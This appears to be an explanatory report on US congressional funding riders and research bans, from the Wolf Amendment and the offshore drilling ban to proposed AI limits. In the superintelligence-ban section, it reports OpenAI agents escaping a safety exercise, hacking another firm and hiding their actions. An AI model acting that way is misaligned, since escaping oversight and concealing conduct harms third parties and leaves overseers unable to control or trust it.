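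NASA never tested the limits of the rider and, like the CDC, gave up more than the law required. Its administrator, Charles Bolden, testified in November 2011 that the agency had suspended its work with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, cancelled a visit by senior Chinese officials and stopped receiving satellite-tracking data from stations in China. It also turned down joint projects that other agencies would have paid for. Two years later NASA barred Chinese scientists from a conference on planets around other stars, and some American astronomers threatened a boycott. Wolf himself wrote that NASA had misread the rider, which did not cover multinational conferences or individual scientists, and NASA reversed the decision.

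### Waivers, renewals and effects

The current rider is section 526 of the fiscal 2026 spending law for the Commerce and Justice departments and the science agencies (Congressional Record, 2026). NASA or the White House science office can go ahead with an activity if it first consults the FBI and then certifies that the activity meets two conditions. It must pose no risk of giving technology or information that matters to national or economic security to China, and it must not involve knowing contact with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. The certification must reach the appropriations committees and the FBI at least 30 days before the activity and list its agenda, participants, place and date.

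The Wolf Amendment restricts NASA's cooperation with China, but the agency can certify an activity as exempt and only has to notify Congress. Members of Congress often wrongly describe this as a waiver that Congress or the FBI grants. A committee that objects has 30 days to press the agency to cancel. NASA used this process in 2023, when it notified Congress that it would let researchers it funded apply to study rock that a Chinese mission had brought back from the Moon.

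Congress has renewed the rider every year since 2011. The fiscal 2027 bill that the House Appropriations Committee (2026) published in April repeats it word for word. A separate section of the bill requires quarterly reports on official trips to China by staff at NASA, the Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation.

The rider has stopped most direct cooperation between the two space agencies, but there is little sign that it slowed China's space programme. China has since built its own space station and collected rock from the far side of the Moon. The rider is not the only reason the agencies have stayed apart, since the United States had not included China in the International Space Station before 2011 either.

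The ban has been less effective at universities. The House Select Committee on China's *Research Security for America's Future in Space* (May 2026) criticized NASA's enforcement after reviewing projects the agency had supported. The committee found "hundreds of co-authored publications" showing bilateral research relationships, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Stop letting China exploit NASA research*. It blamed universities in particular for failing to check whether their researchers were following the terms of their grants, according to a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, *US House Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (2026).

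A paper written with Chinese colleagues does not prove a violation, because a scientist may have used NASA money for one part of the study and other money for the joint part, and the rider does not cover projects involving several countries. Senator Chuck Grassley and Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the select committee, raised one case with NASA in which all the authors were at Stanford or in China and the paper acknowledged NASA funding. They wrote that without a waiver this raised questions about a possible violation. In February 2026 they also asked the FBI how many waiver requests it had received since fiscal 2015, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress investigates NASA over funding 'bilateral collaboration' with CCP*. Two of the rider's strongest supporters evidently had no count of the exceptions fifteen years after Congress passed it.

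The Trump administration has proposed going much further than Congress. A draft rule from the White House budget office would in effect extend the Wolf limits to every agency and every scientist with federal funding, according to *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), an account of a Washington Post report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The public submitted almost half a million comments, and the Post found that about 88 percent of a sample of 50,000 were negative. The rule was due to take effect in October 2026, but Congress delayed it until December through a bipartisan stopgap spending bill.

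### When a president refuses to spend

Presidents can also resist Congress by not spending money it has provided, a practice called impoundment. President Richard Nixon did this on a large scale, and Congress responded with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. Under the act, a president may ask Congress to cancel funds and withhold them for up to 45 days of congressional session while it decides. If Congress does not agree, the government must make the money available. The president may also delay spending for a few reasons, such as saving money through efficiency, but not because of a policy disagreement.

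Trump says the Impoundment Control Act is unconstitutional. After he returned to office in 2025, his administration froze or cancelled spending across the government, including research grants. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found several violations that year, and in August it concluded that NIH had broken the law by cancelling grants and holding up new ones. The White House budget office rejected GAO's findings. The Act lets the head of GAO sue for the release of money, but GAO did so only once in the Act's first 50 years, in 1975.

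Courts have given limited help to the people who lost money. On 21 August 2025 the Supreme Court let NIH keep withholding about $783 million in cancelled grants, because claims for the money probably belonged in the court that hears contract disputes. A different majority left in place a ruling against the policy guidance behind the cancellations. The following week Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid. Congress has 45 days to act on such a request, but fewer than that remained in the fiscal year, so much of the money would expire first. GAO considers this manoeuvre, known as a pocket rescission, illegal. On 26 September the Supreme Court let the administration hold back $4 billion of the aid, finding that the Impoundment Control Act probably barred the aid groups' lawsuit. The order was provisional and did not decide whether the manoeuvre was lawful, but the fiscal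 year ended four days later.

Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon and six colleagues proposed an amendment to suspend the president's powers to delay or cancel funds for all of fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Record. Congress did not adopt it but passed narrower limits. For example, the fiscal 2026 science spending law bars three agencies from using money to change the rates they pay universities for research overheads.

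A president can make a halt last longer than Congress wants by impounding funds, which means refusing to spend money Congress has appropriated. If Congress funded a nuclear test, a president could keep the testing moratorium going by withholding the money. Withholding money for gun research could bring back the old freeze on that research without a rider. The Impoundment Control Act would make this unlawful in many cases, but a researcher could lose a year or more before anyone enforced it.

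A president cannot break a funding ban by refusing to spend money, because the ban already sets the permitted spending at zero. To do the forbidden work, officials have to commit money, and the Antideficiency Act then applies. A president would need to claim that the ban is unconstitutional, as in 2011, or find money that the ban does not cover.

Officials may still spend unlawfully if nobody is likely to stop them. During the October 2025 government shutdown, Congress had passed no appropriation for military pay, but Trump ordered the Pentagon to pay the troops anyway. It used about $8 billion left over in research accounts. Many budget experts thought this was illegal, but the troops wanted their pay, few members of Congress wanted to oppose the payments, and hardly anyone else could have shown the harm needed to sue.

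### Money that a rider does not reach

Congress has recently provided large sums outside the yearly spending bills through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending laws by simple majority. The reconciliation law of July 2025 gave the Pentagon about $150 billion, much of it available for several years. Only half had been committed almost a year later, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

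A rider limited to funds in "this Act" does not cover money from the 2025 reconciliation law. If the fiscal 2027 defence bill barred work on a particular weapon in those words, the Pentagon could still lawfully pay for the work with the 2025 money, as long as the work fell within one of the purposes Congress had approved for it. Congress would struggle to add the ban to the reconciliation law itself, because Senate rules let any member challenge a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, and keeping it then takes 60 votes.

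The Wolf Amendment has this gap because section 526 covers only money from "this Act". NASA received almost $10 billion from the 2025 law on top of its yearly budget, as SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027* outlines. The practical effect is probably small, because Congress assigned the extra money to specific projects such as rockets and spacecraft, and none of it was for work with China.

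The fiscal 2026 law that contains the Wolf Amendment also has riders with wider wording.

| Section and subject | Money covered | Does it reach the 2025 reconciliation money? |
|---|---|---|
| 526, work with China | Funds from "this Act" | No |
| 538, moving Guantanamo detainees to the United States | Funds in "this or any other Act" | Arguable, since that money came from an earlier year's law |
| 542, changes to research overhead rates | Funds in this or earlier science spending acts, "or otherwise made available" to three named agencies | Yes |

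Congress can also move the spending back into the yearly bill. The administration asked for part of its fiscal 2027 defence budget as one-time money, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's bill provides nearly $69 billion of that as ordinary appropriations, according to the committee's *Defense, 2027*. The committee wanted steadier funding for weapons production, but the change would also make the money subject to every rider in the bill.

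## What decides how long a ban lasts?

Yearly riders have mostly outlasted standing laws in the US, even though a rider ends unless Congress renews it and a standing law lasts until Congress repeals it. Congress has renewed the embryo-research rider for 30 years. Its open-ended ban on nuclear testing lapsed after 19 months, and its open-ended ban on research into low-yield nuclear weapons lasted ten years.

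The table lists ten bans in the order Congress passed them. One, which blocked new oil and gas leasing off much of the American coast for 27 years, has nothing to do with research. It belongs here because it is the clearest case of a long-lived rider collapsing.

| Ban | Begun | Form | Legal life | Practical life | What ended the legal ban | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon research without military relevance | 1969 | One-year condition | 1 year | Unclear | Congress softened the wording | Most of it continued |
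| Offshore oil leasing | 1981 | Yearly rider | 27 years | Over 40 years on the Atlantic and Pacific coasts | Congress left it out of a stopgap bill | Gulf of Mexico, onshore fields |
| Anti-satellite missile tests | 1985 | Dated ban, renewed twice | Under 3 years | 22 years between satellite shots | Expiry | Missile-defence interceptors |
| Nuclear explosive tests | 1992 | Standing law with dated stages and a trigger clause | 9-month halt, later a 19-month ban | 34 years so far | India's tests | Simulation, subcritical experiments |
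| Low-yield warhead research | 1993 | Standing law | 10 years | About 26 years until a new low-yield warhead | Repeal | Little sign that it moved |
| Embryo research | 1996 | Yearly rider | 30 years so far | Stopped federal funding only | Still in force | Companies, states, donors, other countries |
| Gun-control advocacy by the CDC | 1996 | Yearly rider | 30 years so far | About 20 years of little gun research | Still in force, but funding returned in 2019 | Partly to the Justice Department |
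| Total Information Awareness | 2003 | One-year ban | Fiscal 2004 | Ended the public programme | Expiry | Intelligence agencies |
| Space cooperation with China | 2011 | Yearly rider | 15 years so far | 15 years for most direct contact | Still in force | China's own programme, multinational projects |
| Trials of heritable embryo editing | 2015 | Yearly rider | 11 years so far | 11 years so far | Still in force | Clinics abroad |

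### How the drilling ban collapsed

A company needs a lease from the Interior Department to drill for oil in federal waters. Congress could therefore stop private drilling by denying officials the money to sell leases, much as the embryo-editing rider stops private trials by keeping the FDA from accepting applications.

Congress put a ban on offshore oil and gas leasing in the Interior Department's spending bill every year from fiscal 1982. The area it covered changed with each year's bargaining, according to Hagerty's *Outer Continental Shelf Moratoria on Oil and Gas Development* (2011). The ban covered 54 million acres in 1984, 8 million from 1986 to 1988, and 84 million in 1990. In 2003 Congress dropped one Alaskan basin from the ban at the request of the state's delegation. Offshore projects take many years, so a rule that could change every year made them hard to plan. Some leaseholders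 sued to make the government buy back leases they could not use.

A presidential order covered much of the same water. President George H. W. Bush issued it in 1990, and President Clinton extended it to 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Outer Continental Shelf*. Where the two bans overlapped, opening the water would have required lifting both.

In the summer of 2008 American drivers were paying record prices for petrol. On 18 June President George W. Bush called for an end to both bans but said he would not lift the order until Congress acted. He lifted it anyway on 14 July. That left the rider as the only barrier along most of the coast, and it would expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it.

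Democrats controlled both chambers and had long defended the ban. In September they tried a compromise, and the House passed a bill to allow drilling more than 50 miles from shore and raise taxes on oil companies. The Senate had three competing proposals, none of which could easily attract 60 votes, according to The Spokesman-Review's *House OKs bill to allow drilling 50 miles off land*. Less than a week after the House vote, Republicans accused Democratic leaders of writing the old ban back into a draft stopgap spending bill (Snow 2008, *House Democrats plan moratoriums in continuing resolution*).

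The White House told the Democrats that a stopgap spending bill containing the drilling ban was "an absolute nonstarter", according to Roll Call's *House CR Will Allow Drilling Ban to Expire* (2008). Congress was already dealing with a banking crisis, and a veto would have risked a government shutdown as well. Speaker Nancy Pelosi gave way, and on 24 September the House passed the bill without the ban by 370 votes to 58. The Senate passed it three days later.

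Those votes are a poor measure of support for drilling, because the bill also funded most of the government. Most supporters of the ban voted for the bill, even though it ended the ban. The Washington Times (2008) reported that 51 of the 58 members who voted against the bill were Republicans, whose party wanted to end the ban.

Stopgap bills usually carry old riders forward. In 2008 the president was willing to refuse a stopgap bill that kept the offshore drilling ban, so the pressure to pass a funding bill, which normally protects riders, worked against the ban. Pelosi's spokesman said a new president would have to settle the matter. By March 2009 Democrats held the White House and both chambers, and they passed an omnibus spending law that renewed the embryo rider but left out the drilling ban. Six months earlier they could have kept the ban by copying a paragraph, but restoring it now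 meant closing waters that were legally open, and they did not try to do so in that law.

Very little drilling followed. The government has held no lease sale in the Atlantic since 1983 and none in the Pacific since 1984, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Five-Year Offshore Oil and Gas Leasing Program* (2025). It scheduled one sale off Virginia but cancelled it after the April 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Some older leases off southern California still produce oil.

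In November 2025 the Trump administration proposed 34 new offshore oil and gas lease sales over five years, with six off California, 21 off Alaska and seven in the Gulf. It proposed none in the Atlantic, where most governors of coastal states oppose drilling. The plan is a first draft, and in spring 2026 BOEM, the Interior Department agency running the leasing programme, was still reviewing public comments on the environmental effects of the California sales. That August, Representative Jimmy Panetta and local officials gathered in Monterey to restate their opposition, according to Monterey County NOW's *Panetta, local officials prepare for next round of offshore oil and gas*.

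Demand is also weak in waters already open to drilling. In August 2026 the government offered 81 million acres in the Gulf, and companies bid on about 0.4 percent of them, even though war with Iran had pushed oil prices to four-year highs (MarineLink's *81m Acres Opened in Gulf of America Lease Sale* (2026)). We can't infer from this how much companies would bid for the Californian coast, which has had no sale for four decades, but it suggests that the ban was one of several reasons companies stayed away.

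### How long riders usually last

Long-lived bans like those in the table are unusual. For *Congressional Power over Executive Branch Policy Making*, MacDonald (2013) searched every appropriations law from 1989 to 2009, except the one that funds Congress itself, for riders that stopped agencies from issuing particular regulations. He found 105. They lasted 4.88 years on average, but the median was only two years, so a few very long-lived riders raise the average. The true average is somewhat higher, because he could track riders still in force in 2009 only up to that year.

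MacDonald tested whether riders depend on divided government, in which the president's party does not control both chambers of Congress. He reasoned that Congress needs riders most when it disagrees with the president and cannot ask the White House to restrain an agency. In an earlier article, *Limitation Riders and Congressional Influence over Bureaucratic Policy Decisions* (2010), he had found that Congress passes more of these riders under divided government.

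The 2013 study estimated the chance that Congress would drop a rider in a given year if the rider had lasted until then. When one party took control of the presidency and both chambers, that chance rose by 40 to 72 percent, depending on the model. There is weaker evidence that the chance fell when divided government continued. The drop was about a quarter, but it appeared only in models that also accounted for the type of agency and regulation, and it was statistically significant only by a loose standard.

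One of MacDonald's examples shows why many riders are short-lived. In 1999 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed higher fees for pesticide makers, and Congress blocked the increase with a rider that it renewed for several years. In 2004 Congress wrote its own fee schedule into law, so the rider was no longer needed. Other riders end because the agency compromises. MacDonald thinks that even the threat of a rider can be enough to get a compromise, so a short-lived rider does not always mean that Congress lost.

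The research bans do not follow his pattern. All five yearly riders in the table began under divided government and outlasted at least one period in which a single party controlled the presidency and both chambers. The drilling ban ended under divided government, when his results would suggest that it was safest. A likely reason is that a rider against one regulation is no longer needed once the agency gives up, while supporters of a ban on embryo research want it to bind every future president, including those from their own party.

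Political scientists have also studied why Congress makes so much policy in spending bills. An ordinary bill fails if either the 41 senators needed to sustain a filibuster or a president with enough allies to uphold a veto prefers existing law. If a spending bill fails, the alternative is no money at all, which almost nobody wants. Ryan and Minkoff's *Legislative Gridlock and Policymaking Through the Appropriations Process* examines laws from 1947 onwards and finds that appropriations acts grow longer as the parties' positions move apart, but finds no such effect for other laws. Its word count cannot distinguish an important rider from a trivial one, and it leaves out stopgap bills.

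If they are right, polarization should lead to more bans passed as riders and make those riders harder to turn into permanent law. The history of the embryo rider fits this, since neither side has managed to replace it with a statute of its own.

Legal scholars have worried more about the quality of these decisions. The law professor Neal Devins argued in the 1980s that the appropriations process prevents Congress from considering policy fully, although he accepted that riders are sometimes necessary. His criticism weakens a common argument for temporary laws, that an expiry date makes lawmakers reconsider a policy when they know more. Yearly riders expire, but Congress seldom reconsiders the policy when it renews them. For example, it has not changed the embryo rider's definition since 1997, although embryo models have made that definition harder to apply.

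Judging by MacDonald's median, the typical research ban is probably much shorter-lived than the ten in the table, though his riders concern regulations and are only a rough guide to research. Most of the ten are there because they lasted long enough, or caused enough trouble, for people to write about them. A rider that stopped a minor project for a year and then disappeared leaves little trace. Ten cases can show that an explanation sometimes fails, but not how often it holds, especially when several possible causes are present at once.

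### Five explanations

With that caution, the table is useful for testing the most common explanations of why some bans last. None fits every case. The best explanation is that a ban or halt lasts when it stays in place by default and ending it takes effort.

How long a ban lasts depends more on which outcome is easier in practice than on what formally happens if Congress does nothing. Yearly riders have mostly outlasted standing laws, even though riders expire unless Congress renews them. Copying the embryo rider into the next bill is easier than fighting to remove it. Renewing the anti-satellite ban never became routine in this way. Its supporters had to win a vote of the whole House in 1988, and they narrowly lost.

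The same idea explains why an activity often stays stopped after its legal ban ends. A president who wants a nuclear test must order one and wait years for it. An administration that wants drilling off California must plan the sale, study its effects and probably defend it in court. In four of the six cases where the legal ban has ended, the halt or gap lasted much longer than the law. In gun research, by contrast, grants resumed while the rider stayed in force.

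Bans also often lasted where people had a substitute for what was banned. People who have a tolerable alternative put less effort into ending a ban. Weapons laboratories replaced nuclear tests with simulations, and oil companies could drill in the Gulf of Mexico and, later, in onshore shale. Stem-cell scientists found private money and, from 2007, could use reprogrammed skin cells. But oil companies still had the Gulf in 2008, when the offshore drilling ban ended, and gun research stayed small for years even though it had no good substitute for federal funding.

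A substitute can also defeat a ban's purpose if Congress wants to stop a capability and not just one programme. In 2008, for example, the US destroyed a satellite with a missile-defence interceptor.

The number of people who stand to gain from ending a ban also seems to affect how long it lasts, but only in some cases. The drilling ban ended when drivers, a very large group, were angry about fuel prices. The gun rider hurt few researchers, and the freeze on their work lasted about two decades. But the embryo rider survived even though stem-cell research had majorities in both chambers in 2006 and 2007. The ban on low-yield weapons research ended in 2003 although the Pentagon had no requirement for such a weapon. The ban's opponents needed only a sympathetic president and a majority in both chambers.

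The size of the group harmed by a ban matters less than whether its members feel the harm directly and blame the ban for it. Drivers saw petrol prices every week, but patients could not see which treatments, if any, the embryo rider had delayed. Opponents of drilling can be as motivated as drivers. In 2006 Congress closed much of the eastern Gulf near Florida until June 2022, and in 2020 President Trump, who favours drilling elsewhere, extended the closure to 2032. Florida's beaches, fisheries and military training areas gave him reasons to do so.

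The behaviour of rivals explains the least about how long a ban lasts. If the United States stops only while its rivals do, its halts should end when a rival goes ahead. The legal ban on nuclear testing did end when another country tested, but the United States has not resumed testing, even though several countries have tested. Congress let the anti-satellite ban expire in 1988 although no Soviet test had triggered its end. The Wolf Amendment has continued while China built its own space station, because its supporters wanted to deny China technology, not to persuade it to stop anything.

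Rival countries' actions have more effect on the argument for a ban than on how long it lasts. For example, supporters of the anti-satellite ban could cite the Soviet Union's own pause.

Finally, equipment and skills may decay until nobody can easily restart the work. Decay is part of the reason a nuclear test would take years to prepare, and gun research lost a generation of specialists. The Atlantic coast has had no federal lease sale for more than 40 years, so an oil company would start there almost from nothing. But decay is often slower or easier to reverse than it looks. Gun-violence research grew quickly once federal money returned, and the weapons laboratories soon produced a low-yield warhead by modifying an existing design. Decay lengthens a halt most when the work needs special sites or trained people that no other work keeps in use.

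## What limits on AI has Congress passed or proposed?

By 5 December 2026 Congress had passed no law that stopped American companies or laboratories from developing AI. It had ordered the Pentagon to report on its use of autonomous weapons and had restricted American investment in Chinese AI. Members had proposed much stronger limits, including a halt to data-centre construction and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would surpass human abilities. In 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws.

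| Measure | Legal form | Who is bound | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of waivers for autonomous weapons | Reporting duty | The Pentagon | Law since December 2025 |
| Limits on investment in Chinese AI | Conduct rules | American investors | Law since December 2025 |
| No AI decision to launch a nuclear weapon | Conduct ban | The Pentagon | In a Senate committee's bill |
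| Halt to data-centre construction | Conduct ban | Companies | Introduced March 2026 |
| Superintelligence ban | Conduct ban | Everyone | Unveiled September 2026 |
| Ten-year halt on state AI laws | Ban on enforcement, later a grant condition | States | Removed by the Senate in July 2025 |

### What the defence bill already requires

Since late 2022, most successful federal lawmaking on AI has happened in the annual defence bill, the NDAA (Kraus, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, 2026). Congress passes the NDAA every year, so it can carry AI provisions that would probably fail alone. The Senate cleared the fiscal 2026 act by 77 votes to 20 (Roll Call, *Senate clears fiscal 2026 NDAA*, 2025).

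Section 1061 of that act deals with autonomous weapons. A Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under this policy, a commander can assess the situation and release a weapon that then operates on its own, without a person approving each shot. Senior officials normally review such a weapon before formal development and again before its use, but the deputy defense secretary can waive the reviews for an "urgent military need".

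Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. It must explain the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*.

Section 1061 is a weaker check than the Wolf Amendment, under which committees hear of NASA's plans with China 30 days in advance. The Pentagon could use a weapon for a month before Congress learned of the waiver. Section 1061 also depends on a directive that the executive branch writes. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump told the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to rewrite it. If the new version requires fewer reviews, there will be fewer waivers to report. Congress would still get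 some information, because earlier defence acts require a briefing after any change to the directive and yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029.

Other parts of the fiscal 2026 act require planning and testing. Section 1535 creates a committee of senior officials to prepare the Pentagon for artificial general intelligence (AGI), commonly understood as AI that could do most work requiring human thought. The committee must report by 31 January 2027, but it has no staff or budget of its own. An earlier version of the bill defined AGI as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", but Congress left that definition out of the final act.

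Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. It counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and it excludes systems still in research or testing. As Basumallik and colleagues point out, some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users.

The act does limit private conduct in one area. Its Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act restricts how American investors can put their own money into AI, chips and high-performance computing linked to China and other "countries of concern". Treasury rules based on a 2023 order by President Biden already prohibited some of these investments and required investors to report others. Some of the rules apply to AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which is easier to measure than intelligence. The COINS Act gives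 the Treasury clear authority from Congress to keep or change such rules.

### Keeping AI out of the decision to launch

In 2023 Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck proposed the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act, a funding ban that did not become law. According to ExecutiveGov, it would have barred using federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control". It also covered systems that "select or engage targets" for a nuclear launch, according to an excerpt on TechYes. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear policy already promised to keep a human "in the loop", but that promise was not law.

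In June 2026, the idea returned as a ban on conduct in S. 4784, the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027. The bill would prohibit using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would also prohibit autonomous weapons from using lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). A third prohibition covers tracking and profiling people in the United States.

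The change of form matters little in practice, because only the government has nuclear weapons to launch. A spending limit would also have been awkward, since the decision to launch costs almost nothing. The change in scope matters more, because the committee's bill would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets, though a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York would. Under the committee's bill, an AI system could recommend a strike and propose the targets, as long as a person made the decision. With only minutes to decide, that person might have little basis for disagreeing.

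Most of the committee's language came from the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Democrats Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island. It would bar the defense secretary from using AI "for the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon" unless another statute provides otherwise. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan had proposed a ban on using AI for "the execution of launching or detonating" such a weapon in the U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026). Read literally, her wording covers the steps that carry out a launch order, while the Coons-Reed wording covers only the decision to give one.

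The Coons-Reed bill also supports military AI. It would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of the technology, with human oversight. Its ban on domestic surveillance exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law", so the ban would add little to existing law. The bill would let the Pentagon exempt a weapon that no person continuously monitors, if the department found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no defence committee objected within 30 days. A president could probably ignore a committee's objection, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress must pass a law to overturn an executive decision.

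A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, helped make the subject a higher priority. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon retaliated. If suppliers must allow every lawful use, the law becomes the main limit on what the military can do with their models.

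The committee approved its bill 18 to 9, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026). All nine opponents were Democrats, including Gillibrand, Slotkin and Mark Kelly of Arizona, who had each written AI proposals. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to take up the bill, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Democrats were protesting the war in Iran.

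The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The version that its Armed Services Committee approved in June requires the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 and consider many of the same issues, but leaves it more discretion.

Committee leaders will probably settle the difference in private. They did so for the fiscal 2026 act, which never went to a formal conference committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. The fiscal 2027 bill was still pending on 5 December, and the process will start again if it does not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January, according to Christian (2026) in *They’re Voting On It In The Dark*, a personal newsletter. That would delay the nuclear clause but might not kill it, because Democrats wrote most of it and will control both chambers.

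Congress could also attach an AI rider to the yearly defence spending bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's version for fiscal 2027, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), was still a committee draft in mid-November. Violators of a rider would face heavier penalties under the Antideficiency Act, but the rider would normally expire within a year.

### Stopping data centres until Congress acts

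Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, who had argued for the stricter nuclear test ban in 1992, introduced the first of two much broader AI bills on 25 March 2026. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres, regardless of who paid for them. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

The bill treats a site as an AI data centre if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term the bill does not define. A site also qualifies if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or equipment that can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. An inspector could check the second test by examining the building alone, but that test might also cover a large scientific computing centre that has nothing to do with AI.

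Existing data centres could keep running, so companies could continue training models on the chips they have. But the definition includes equipment such as server racks, and "upgrading" would probably cover replacing old chips with faster ones. Over a few years, the limit on upgrades could matter as much as the limit on new buildings.

The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress enacted laws that met three sets of conditions:

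- the government reviews and approves AI products before their release, to ensure that they are safe and effective
- workers share in the economic gains, and policies prevent AI from displacing them
- new data centres do not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and they create union jobs and need the consent of nearby communities

One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. By contrast, the 1992 testing law's final ban ended automatically when India set off a nuclear device. Under Sanders's bill, a foreign rival's progress would not lift the moratorium, and Congress would have to agree on labour, energy and product safety before construction could restart. A future Congress could instead repeal the moratorium, but unless it had the votes, the halt would continue by default, as the longest-lived bans have.

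Enforcement is the bill's weak point. The energy secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fines or prison terms. A company that kept building might face little more than a lawsuit and trouble with its next permit.

The bill tries to prevent displacement by requiring the commerce secretary to block exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training and running AI at scale, to any country without comparable safeguards. The ban would take effect the day the bill became law, before the United States itself had those safeguards, so it would at first cover almost every country, including close allies.

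The bill's findings quote industry leaders in support of a pause. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both said in 2026 that they would favour slowing down if others did the same. Neither statement supports a halt by the United States alone, which is how the bill's construction ban would begin.

### What would a superintelligence ban forbid?

In early September 2026 Sanders announced a second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, with Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, his announcement referred to an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked another firm. The agents were looking for answers for an assignment, and they tried to hide what they were doing.

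Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and the bill would make it illegal to develop or deploy a system that meets either one.

The first definition covers AI that shows, or that someone could easily modify to show, abilities that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The word "match" makes this much stricter than the bill's name suggests, because most people use "superintelligence" for AI well beyond human level and "AGI" for AI that equals it. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI. If he was right, the definition may already cover Astra, which is on sale.

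The second definition covers AI able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. This is closer to what supporters of a ban fear, but it is hard to apply because no one can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government. A regulator would have to rely on weaker evidence. NIH faces a similar problem with embryo models.

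The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. Deception is a difficult criterion because the agents in the hacking incident had already tried it. Unless the bill sets a threshold for how much of an ability counts, companies would face the uncertainty that weapons scientists faced when Congress barred research that "could lead to" a low-yield warhead.

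Besides the permanent ban, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set rules for safe development and for reviewing models. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public. Casar said the pause would not apply to all AI. The department would also monitor advanced systems and oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

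Ending this pause would require action by the executive branch, while ending the data-centre moratorium would require a new law. The closest precedent for the pause is the long halt on IVF research after the health department dissolved its review board. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving the new department unstaffed, while one who wanted faster development could set it up quickly with lenient rules.

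The penalties are far heavier than those for breaking a funding ban. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, compared with two years under the Antideficiency Act. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means being forced to dissolve. The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely result of the current path. Their support is notable because the bill would restrict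 their employers, but a few endorsements do not show what most of their colleagues think.

Some critics shared the sponsors' fears. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He has called for an enforceable deal between the United States and China. According to Casar, others, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

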